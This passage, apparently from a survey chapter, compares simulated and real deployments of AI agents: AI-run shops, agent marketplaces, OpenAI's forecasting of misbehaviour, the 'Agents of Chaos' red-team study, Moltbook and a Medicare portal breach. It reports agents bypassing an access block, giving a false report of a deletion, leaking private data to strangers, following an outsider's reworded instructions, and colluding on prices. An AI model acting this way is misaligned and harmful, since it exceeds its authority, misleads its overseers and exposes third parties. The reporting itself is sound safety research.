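Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent, called Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item, look up past customers, and collect payment before ordering. Its prompt also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Customers then faced higher prices and longer waits, but Claudius could usually keep its promises. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

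Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and ruled on exceptions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price. Cash denied more than 100 requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Another new agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise. It was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

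It is hard to tell which change helped most, because Anthropic upgraded the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts, so the company handed it over to journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the journalists talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. Part of the improvement in Anthropic's own office was therefore probably due to employees no longer pressing for discounts.

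Some of the remaining mistakes came from rules that the agents didn't know or didn't apply. Cash was ready to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions months in advance, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, which was below California's minimum wage and which it had no authority to promise.

The second phase also included a small real-world example of the kind of drift seen in game worlds. Claudius and Cash sometimes chatted all night, and their messages about sales turned into declarations of "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs saw similar escalation in several models when they talked to themselves or to other agents. In one case, a manager agent waited about half an hour for a reply about refunds, then began writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filed many meaningless notes and tasks.

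Stricter prompts eventually stopped the nightly conversations. Andon Labs saw no agent act on the grand language, and in months of work no junior agent tried to overrule the manager. Long exchanges between agents can evidently change how they talk in a real business as well as in a simulated town, but the shops provide less evidence that such exchanges change how agents act.

### Building the real troubles into the simulation

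Andon Labs revised the benchmark based on its experience. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs its machine for a full simulated year and must deal with dishonest or hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs per model. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000, and the best models earn a small fraction of that.

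In a competitive run from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same simulated street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, though an agent without rivals might have earned more. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors but soon undercut it, so the price-fixing agreement began to fail without any new competitor entering the market.

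People also outperform agents in other detailed simulations. *MerchantBench* simulates an online shop for 365 days, using 98,843 real product records. It tested eight models in 48 runs, and the best set-up ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, lists several more simulated businesses, including a supermarket, and warns that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. The reason matters to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a shop, because switching suppliers may prevent losses caused by a hostile supplier but will not prevent those caused by the agent's forgetfulness.

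Andon Labs' real vending machines seem to have done better than these scores would suggest. Petersson told Fortune that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent in Anthropic's office (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He is a founder judging his own product, and he gave no accounts to support his opinion. If he is right, the simulation overstated agents' real-world performance in 2025 and understates it now. That is possible, because the simulation scores agents on profit over a difficult year, while the office machine has a captive market, friendly staff and no rent.

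### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses because vending machines had become "too easy" for frontier models, according to a company remark quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna also managed two human employees and that the founders planned to use what they learned to improve their benchmarks.

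In April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss!* (2026) described the shop as reportedly profitable. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot. That is a loss of about $8,000 a month, slightly more than the rent, although it is unclear which costs the figure includes. The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found the shop empty and its goods not very useful. A real shop can fail because too few people come in, whereas a simulated one has a built-in stream of customers that reacts to prices and products.

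Accounts also differ about how much of the work Luna does. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote, the agent claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. The reporter thought people still had to approve every decision. Felix, a clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. When employees quietly correct an agent, the shop's results make the agent look more capable than it would be alone.

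One episode closely matches what the first simulation was designed to measure. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and that someone had to remind it. Luna ran on a much newer model than the agents in *Vending-Bench*, but it also lost track of its own earlier decision.

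An agent called Mona has managed a café in Stockholm since 18 April 2026. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To solve the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these examples from the company's own account. The supplier delivered the eggs even though the café couldn't cook them, whereas an agent in Minecraft can't craft a recipe without the right equipment, so it finds out at once and loses nothing.

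Agents can also fail under a heavy workload. Before a conference, about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, an agent buying supplies for the event. They failed to fool it with a forged letter on hotel paper, but when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before. Petersson told Lichtenberg that agents perform better in simpler operations and that a hundred parallel requests can overwhelm them. In a simulation, time usually doesn't advance until the agent acts, which hides this weakness.

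### A market for colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with agents on both sides, whereas a vending machine has one agent selling to people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees.

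Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time and honoured the deals from one of them. The agents in that copy all ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. A second copy also used only Opus. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants didn't know which copy was real until they completed a survey about all four.

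The table shows how people represented by Opus fared compared with people represented by Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
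| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price in the market was $12, so a difference of $2.50 is substantial. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates could be too high, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities rather than bargained better over the same ones.

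People hardly noticed, rating the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so a sample this small could easily have missed a modest preference.

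Instructions mattered much less than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Buyers who gave their agents the same instruction didn't pay less. Anthropic acknowledges that this somewhat conflicts with earlier research, in which prompting strategies did affect results.

Real belongings changed hands, but the market was still close to a game. Anthropic gave each participant $100, paid the balance as a gift card and guaranteed the exchange. A participant could lose that money or a possession they had offered to sell. The participants were volunteers who worked together, so nobody could take the money and vanish under a new name. In the terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the probability of escape was close to zero. Anthropic points out that the market wasn't especially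 competitive or adversarial.

The agents had no apparent way to tell which copy Anthropic would honour, so the experiment doesn't show whether real consequences change their behaviour. The comparison between Opus and Haiku also comes entirely from the two mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out. Honouring one market still revealed mistakes that would have counted as successes in a simulation that only recorded agreed deals. One employee went to collect a snowboard and found it was the same model he already owned.

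### Forecasting a model's behaviour from old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and other OpenAI researchers started from the opposite end. They used records of real conversations to predict how a new model would behave after its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. It has four steps:

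1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the previous model, with everything that came before them in the conversation.
2. Delete what followed, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model check the replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour, and record how often each occurs.
4. After the release, apply the same checks to the new model's real conversations and compare.

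Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For comparison, they made forecasts from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Some results for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 are below, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Type of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
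|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecasts were fairly good at predicting which of two successive models would misbehave more. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method got the direction right in 12 and the provocative prompts in 7. Williams and colleagues call this directional accuracy, but here it counts as a ranking because it compares two models. The 1.5 threshold makes the method look better than it would in practice, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparable cases, the method was right in 20 and the provocative prompts in 16.

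Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. But some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast that only separates the common kinds from the rare ones can also achieve a high correlation. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed a lot.

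The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations in the simulator. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the original rates had to come from the artificial environment. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using out-of-date conversations contributed much less to the error.

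These results have some weaknesses. Williams and colleagues improved their pipeline after GPT-5.4 came out, although they froze the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They corrected errors afterwards and warn against treating the final comparison with provocative prompts as confirmatory. The same automated checks measured misbehaviour before and after release, so the forecasts could match the measured outcomes even if the checks counted the wrong things. The data also leave out business customers and conversations with file attachments.

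Another benefit of using real conversations was that the models rarely identified them as tests. Outsiders can use the method too, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

The method covers one assistant's next reply to one person, not the user's reaction or what the assistant does afterward. Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because the simulator has to invent what each tool would have returned. Letting an unreleased model use live systems would risk the harm the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues tested a simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model guess which of two versions was real. When the simulator had no help, its version passed for the real one 11.6% of the time.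 When it had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access, its version passed 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Replay is less reliable for a society of agents. Suppose a new model replies differently from the old one in only 1% of messages. Replaying a single message is still a good approximation, but after 100 messages, about 63% of conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) will contain at least one different reply, and everything that follows may differ too. In a town, each agent's words and actions are also input to the others. Grok agents committed far fewer offences in Emergence World's mixed town than in their own, so a record of one town could not have been replayed to simulate the other.

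The method would also miss rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Which claims survived the move

Simulation findings held up best when they showed only that a kind of failure could happen. The confusion that derailed simulated vending machines in 2025 also affected the real shops, as with the made-up payment account and Luna's forgotten policy. But many real failures arose in situations nobody had simulated, such as a customer asking for a car or a café having no stove.

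Almost no paired tests have checked whether a change moves results in the same direction in simulation and in reality. To test this, Andon Labs would have to make the same single change, such as adding a manager agent, to both the simulated machine and a real one. Anthropic made many changes at once, and only to the real shops. Newer models appear to do better in both settings, but the real shops also got better tools, and the simulated scores are hard to compare because the benchmark changed.

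How well a test ranks models seems to depend on how realistic it is. Forecasts based on ordinary conversations usually identified which of two OpenAI models would misbehave more, while those based on provocative prompts did little better than chance. Nobody has published such a check for shops. Andon Labs had used six models in its real machines by August 2025, but its report doesn't rank them, so we don't know whether the best model in the simulation is also the best at running a real shop.

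Rates and profit levels transferred worst. In the 2025 simulation, the best model scored more than twice the human baseline, but a newer model then lost money in an easy real location. OpenAI's forecasts did better because they came from its own users' conversations, but they were still off by a factor of 1.75 on average and by a factor of 21 in one case.

Most of the large errors in both the shops and OpenAI's study seem to come from the environment. Claudius faced customers who argued, Vendo faced many requests at once, and GPT-5.4 faced tools that behaved differently from the simulated ones. Researchers can reduce such errors by copying details from records of real use, as Andon Labs did for Vending-Bench 2 and OpenAI did with its tool simulator. Designers of simulated towns have far fewer records to copy, because hardly any groups of agents have operated together for weeks in the real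 economy.

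## Agents deployed among strangers, attackers and regulators

Since early 2026, some groups of agents have operated among strangers, with working email accounts and under real laws. These deployments include what game worlds lack, such as strangers who want something from an agent and governments that demand an explanation. Nobody designed them to isolate causes, so they reveal little about why agents behave as they do.

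### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes eleven representative cases, the last of which happened after the two weeks ended. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, stored files and a scheduler. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual computer, where it could run any command. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6.

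Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or stop it. Everyone else was a non-owner and had no authority over it. The researchers gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, which OpenClaw's guidance warns against, so the results apply best to careless deployments.

| Case | What happened | Who set it off | Spread to other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash disabled its own email program to protect a secret | Non-owner | No |
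| 2 | Agents ran file commands for strangers, and Ash handed over 124 email records | Non-owners | No |
| 3 | Jarvis revealed a Social Security number, a bank account and medical details | Non-owner | No |
| 4 | Ash and Flux answered each other for about an hour, and Ash started processes with no end point | Non-owner | Yes |
| 5 | Doug and Mira kept growing files for a stranger, and the mail server stopped working | Non-owner | No |
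| 6 | Quinn's replies on sensitive political subjects broke off | Model provider | No |
| 7 | Ash deleted memories and agreed to leave the chat server | Non-owner | No |
| 8 | Ash wiped its own files and handed over control | Non-owner posing as the owner | No |
| 9 | Doug taught Mira to download research papers | Researchers | Yes, usefully |
| 10 | Ash followed rules that an outsider kept rewriting | Non-owner | Yes |
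| 11 | Ash circulated a false accusation | Non-owner posing as the owner | Yes |

Nine of the eleven cases began with someone who did not own the agent. The agents' responses depended heavily on how a request looked. The agent Jarvis refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in an email, but then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. The details belonged to an invented person. A test made up only of obviously forbidden requests would have missed this leak.

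Shapira and colleagues trace many of these failures to a basic property of language models. The owner's instructions and a stranger's message reach the model as text in the same prompt, and nothing in that text proves who wrote it. Better software can check some identities, but the researchers regard the weakness as structural. This weakness rarely matters in a game world, where the software normally identifies every speaker correctly.

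Ash recognised an impostor in one conversation and refused to cooperate, but it obeyed the same person in a new conversation, where it couldn't see the earlier exchange. This fits the earlier analysis of names that are easy to replace, because a cheat could escape punishment by starting again.

In the first case, a researcher told Ash a secret by email and then wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation it wiped its email set-up instead. It reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. He had to reinstall the mail software, and told Ash, "You broke my toy." The only real loss was his time, but in a business, Ash's false report might have cost more than the missing software.

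Another researcher exploited a mistake by Ash. The agent had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them rejected every remedy it offered as inadequate. Ash removed names from its memory, showed what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the server. It refused to delete its entire memory file, though another agent argued that it should. After more than an hour, Ash's owner told it that the server was its own, and it immediately agreed to stay. A single message from its principal was enough to change its decision, which supports the argument that game worlds without principals overstate how far agents can go astray, although the owner still has to notice in time.

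### What agents passed on to each other

Ash had accepted a written "constitution" for managing the chat server, which an outsider could still edit. When the outsider added harmful instructions, Ash refused about half the time. The outsider then reworded them, sometimes drawing on Ash's refusal, and Ash eventually complied every time. Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down and removed people from the server. It also sent the constitution to Jarvis without being asked, which gave the outsider a possible way to influence a second agent.

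In the last case, someone posing as Ash's owner invented an emergency and asked Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its contacts within minutes, and according to the study's logs, the impersonator reached more than 50 agents by deceiving one.

The agents also shared useful knowledge through the same channels. Doug's first instructions for downloading papers failed on Mira's computer because its set-up was different, and the two agents together found a method that worked. Doug also noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them and warned Mira, which had complied. Mira promised to refuse in future. This is the closest the study comes to showing a norm, since the two agents agreed on a rule and one expected the other to follow it. But Shapira and colleagues found no record of the rule in Mira's memory files, so Mira may have lost it when the conversation ended.

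Ash's case also complicates the idea of drift, which requires that nobody has changed the agent's instructions. OpenClaw agents keep their instructions in files they can edit themselves, and the outsider's rules reached Ash through such a file. An operator who sees only that an agent behaves differently from last week can't tell drift from a takeover without checking those files. Akkil and colleagues attributed Kade's thefts in Emergence World to its neighbours' influence, and they could at least be fairly sure that no stranger had rewritten its prompt.

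### What the agents refused

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that failed. One agent refused to pass malicious instructions on to other agents or to give out restricted technical content, although a researcher tried to get the content with more than 14 variations of an approach combining false signs of authority with role-play. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, however harmless the researcher made the request sound. Jarvis, which had already given away private emails, refused to alter them.

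Doug and Mira rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that a thief had taken over his accounts. They were right to reject it, but their check was poor. They asked the owner's chat account whether the account was genuine, and a thief in control of it would also have said yes. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as confirmation. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of impostors together miss 1%, but two agents asking the same account the same question still miss 10%.

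These refusals and the failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the researchers didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them had posed as the owner without success before one got through. The study also doesn't support a ranking of models. Ash appears in seven of the eleven cases, but that may reflect how much attention people paid to it. Even Doug and Mira, which ran on the same model, responded differently to the same request to move a file. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that such vulnerabilities exist, for which one clear example is enough.

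The agents rarely acted on their own initiative. OpenClaw woke them every 30 minutes and let them schedule their own tasks, but they mostly waited for detailed instructions, even when their owner had told them to work independently. A game world's software prompts its agents for one action after another, so part of the busy social life in simulated towns may come from this repeated prompting rather than from the model.

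### A social network for agents

After the email incident, Ash's owner told it to write a post about the previous day, and Ash published its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password, although the person whose secret it was had asked for the deletion. This looks like a community clumsily enforcing a norm, but whether Moltbook had norms at all is disputed.

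Moltbook resembled the discussion site Reddit. Agents could post, comment, vote and form topical communities, while people could only read. By late February about 2.6 million agents had registered, but far fewer took part. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the activity of 148,335 agents between 27 January and 28 February, including about a million posts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 120,811 agents had posted by 9 March.

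Three teams studied largely the same posts but looked for different things. Feng and colleagues concluded that agents converge on community norms and enforce them. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found no robust socialization. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agents formed what looked like a social network but did not function as one.

| Study | What counted as evidence | Result |
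|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Groups of similar posts in a community, and complaints about unwelcome posts | At least one such group in 130 of 189 larger communities, and 305 complaints |
| Li and colleagues | Changes in agents' behaviour caused by contact with other agents | Stable averages, little adaptation |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Replies, votes and communities that work as they do on human sites | Hardly any |

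### Similar posts and shared norms

Feng and colleagues took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts and used software to sort the posts into 861 groups by similarity of meaning. They then used a language model to classify whether the ten most typical posts in each group showed a clear norm, and it classified 406 groups as showing one. They checked the model's classifications against posts that created units of a digital token called mbc-20, which have a fixed, easily identified format. Groups that the model labeled as token posts consisted almost entirely of them, and other groups contained almost none.

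The check shows that the judge could tell what a group was about, but not that similar posts amount to a norm, which also requires members to expect the pattern from one another. Agents may write alike because they run on the same model or copy the same template. The token posts, which made up 57% of all posts, looked alike because the token system required it. The method also finds groups at only one point in time, so it can't show that agents became more alike over time, which the word "converge" suggests.

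The complaints are better evidence because they show what agents expected. When token posts flooded the platform, they reached 47 of the 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Agents discussed the flood in 30 of those 47 communities and complained about it in 21. Agents also complained in 30 communities that the flood had not reached. But there were 305 complaints against roughly 600,000 token posts across the platform, and the researchers didn't measure whether complaining made anyone stop. Human forums are also full of complaints about spam, so a model may have learned to complain before it joined Moltbook.

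Li and colleagues set a stricter standard, defining socialization as a change in an agent's behaviour that sustained interaction causes, beyond changes that would have happened anyway. They represented each post as a list of numbers (a vector) and compared days in two ways. One method measures the similarity between the two days' average vectors. The other measures the similarity between every post from one day and every post from the other, then averages those similarities.

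On Moltbook, the daily averages of posts quickly became almost identical, while individual posts remained very different. This can happen when the mix of subjects stays the same from day to day. If half of each day's posts concern travel and half concern programming, and the two subjects have nothing in common, the daily averages have a similarity of 1, but randomly chosen pairs of posts from different days have an average similarity of only 0.5. With 100 equally common, unrelated subjects, that figure would be 0.01. New phrases also kept appearing on Moltbook and old ones kept disappearing. Individual agents barely adjusted to feedback or to the agents they dealt with, and no agent stayed influential for long. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's content depends on its underlying model or first prompt.

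Feng and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they report that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. They measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one. But on 5 February, the platform told agents to check in every half hour instead of every four hours, so an agent whose most popular post appeared on 3 February would probably have posted more afterwards even without upvotes. The study's evidence of drift has a similar problem. Over their first seven days, agents' posts and comments moved slightly away from their stated interests (average similarity fell from 0.509 to 0.476), but the platform's instructions changed during that month.

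### Replies that go nowhere

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared Moltbook with human platforms. Only 3.3% of the connections between agents that interacted went both ways, compared with 22% on Twitter and 30–60% in other online communities. In 85.6% of the discussions with at least one comment, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented on their own posts. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. Most communities had no recognisable subject, and the travel community contained nothing about travel.

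These results are compatible with those of Feng and colleagues. The communities in *MoltNet* had 4.6 groups of similar posts on average, so a community could have one very recognisable type of post and still cover a wide range of subjects. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of agents enforcing norms, but they relied on downvotes and on a model that classified replies by whether they disagreed with the post, and 305 complaints are easy to miss among more than a million posts.

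Agents on Moltbook produced recognisable patterns and sometimes objected to unwelcome posts, but there is little sign that they learned rules from one another. The platform also shows that a busy site can have little social life, so the number of messages, votes or laws may be a poor measure of a game world's success.

Votes did little to restrain bad conduct. In a sample of 2.5 million software-labelled posts and comments, ten of 30,528 accounts produced 20.5% of the toxic, manipulative or malicious material. Those ten accounts together received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. In Emergence World's mixed town, two agents likewise committed most of the crime, but the other residents could vote to delete them.

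### How much did people direct?

Every 30 minutes, agents fetched an instruction file from Moltbook and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of these files and found six changes, which they treat as natural experiments. They conclude that hard limits work, while general advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist.

The experiments are weaker than this conclusion suggests, because everyone received the new instructions at once, leaving no comparison group. On 8 February the platform limited newcomers to three posts and 20 comments on their first day. Their average number of actions then fell from 33 to four. The limit may have stopped a few extremely active accounts, but the newcomers may also have changed, because the token flood began the next day and agents that mint tokens have no reason to comment. Newcomers still published 3.57 posts on average,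 more than the limit allowed. Turning the advice to upvote into an explicit instruction raised the share of comments with upvotes only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

None of the three studies reports how many posts people wrote or ordered, though owners had every opportunity to do both. Each agent needed a person to verify it, and nearly all of the 106,916 linked X accounts belonged to someone with a single agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that owners and agents described themselves in completely different words, and took this as a sign that owners' identities hardly matter. But an owner can dictate a post without sharing a vocabulary with the agent's profile. Ash's owner told it to write its post but didn't choose the words.

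Many accounts may not have been agents in the sense used here. The busiest account that was still active at the end performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. That is too fast for a person or for a language model that reads each post before it answers, so a simple script probably performed them. The token posts also look like the work of people who wanted tokens. Deployed agents usually act on somebody's orders too, so Moltbook's mixture of agents, owners and scripts may resemble an open market better than a sealed game town does. But researchers can't learn from it what agents would do by themselves.

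### An uninvited visit to a Medicare portal

The most consequential incident arose from an ordinary request, with no attacker involved. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had an agent research spending on medicine in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the block, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

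OpenAI discovered the incident in a review that began after about 700 of its agents jointly attacked the software company Hugging Face in July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. News of the incident took much longer to reach the people responsible for the portal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
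|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been informed by about this date |
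| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

The agent had harmless instructions and crossed a boundary to finish an ordinary task. Nobody had given it a tool labelled as criminal, like those Akkil and colleagues gave their agents in Emergence World. A game world can reproduce this only if its designers build a boundary that agents can get around in ways the designers didn't plan. OpenAI was running a test, but the portal belonged to someone else, so by the definition used here the agent was acting in a deployment that nobody had intended.

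This case shows that an agent can behave this way, but little more. The agent was an internal version without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT's agents would do the same. There is also no comparison run in which the same agent had the safeguards or a different task.

### Who answered for it

OpenAI apologised for its agent because an apology from the agent itself would not have mattered. The company admitted on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then travelled from the United States to appear before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)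 reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. A separate Senate inquiry had asked to hear from him and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected, and that it had learned to report incidents even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written. By then the company had confirmed access to data within at least five federal and state government websites. It had disclosed another breached agency only four days earlier (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

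Responsibility was unusually easy to assign here, because OpenAI had built the model, run the agent and chosen the task. It is harder to assign for Ash's destroyed email set-up. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the stranger who made the request, the agent, the owner who left access open, the developers of OpenClaw or the provider of the model. They mention that a court could treat a harmful agent as a defective product, or make the company that developed it give up profits earned unjustly at other people's expense. They don't claim that any settled legal doctrine covers failures of autonomous agents.

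The Australian consequences have so far been mainly political. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the access had broken any law. A rapid review then made 18 recommendations. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on the BBC, says they include a duty to report AI incidents within fixed time limits. It also describes a proposed criminal offence for companies that develop a model that does harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government has accepted every recommendation, including a regulator with the power to impose penalties, but has committed only to considering the change to criminal law. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

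A reporting duty matters because liability deters companies only if somebody finds out about the incident. Suppose an incident costs a company 1,000 in penalties and lost business once it becomes known, and the victim has a 5% chance of noticing it unaided. Staying silent then has an expected cost of 50, while reporting costs 1,000. To make silence cost as much as reporting, the law must add a penalty of 19,000 for concealment, since 5% of 20,000 is 1,000. OpenAI reported without any such law, but it was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face and had more to lose from being caught. Until the law changes, companies in Australia decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

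Voluntary disclosure also distorts the evidence. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents acted against its intentions, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. One incident per organisation in one billion runs would be a rate of one in ten million, but nobody outside the company knows how many of those runs had internet access, how many incidents the review missed or how many involved the same agent. Anthropic told the hearing that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites, but without comparable figures for runs and searches, this doesn't show that its agents behave better. A reporting law would help researchers most if it required companies to state how many runs could have reached an outside system, as well as how many did harm.

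## When agents misjudge whether their world is real

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was taking part in a test, but the portal was real. A model receives both tests and real work as text in its prompt, so it has to infer from details which one it is facing. Its conclusion can change its behavior, so findings from a simulated world depend partly on whether the agents think that world is real.

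Simulation awareness is an agent's stated belief, right or wrong, that its surroundings or the people in them are simulated. Evaluation awareness is its stated belief that someone is testing it. An agent can have one without the other. A Minecraft villager may write that it is in a video game without wondering whether anyone is grading it, while a coding agent may suspect a test when its work is real.

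### Two opposite errors

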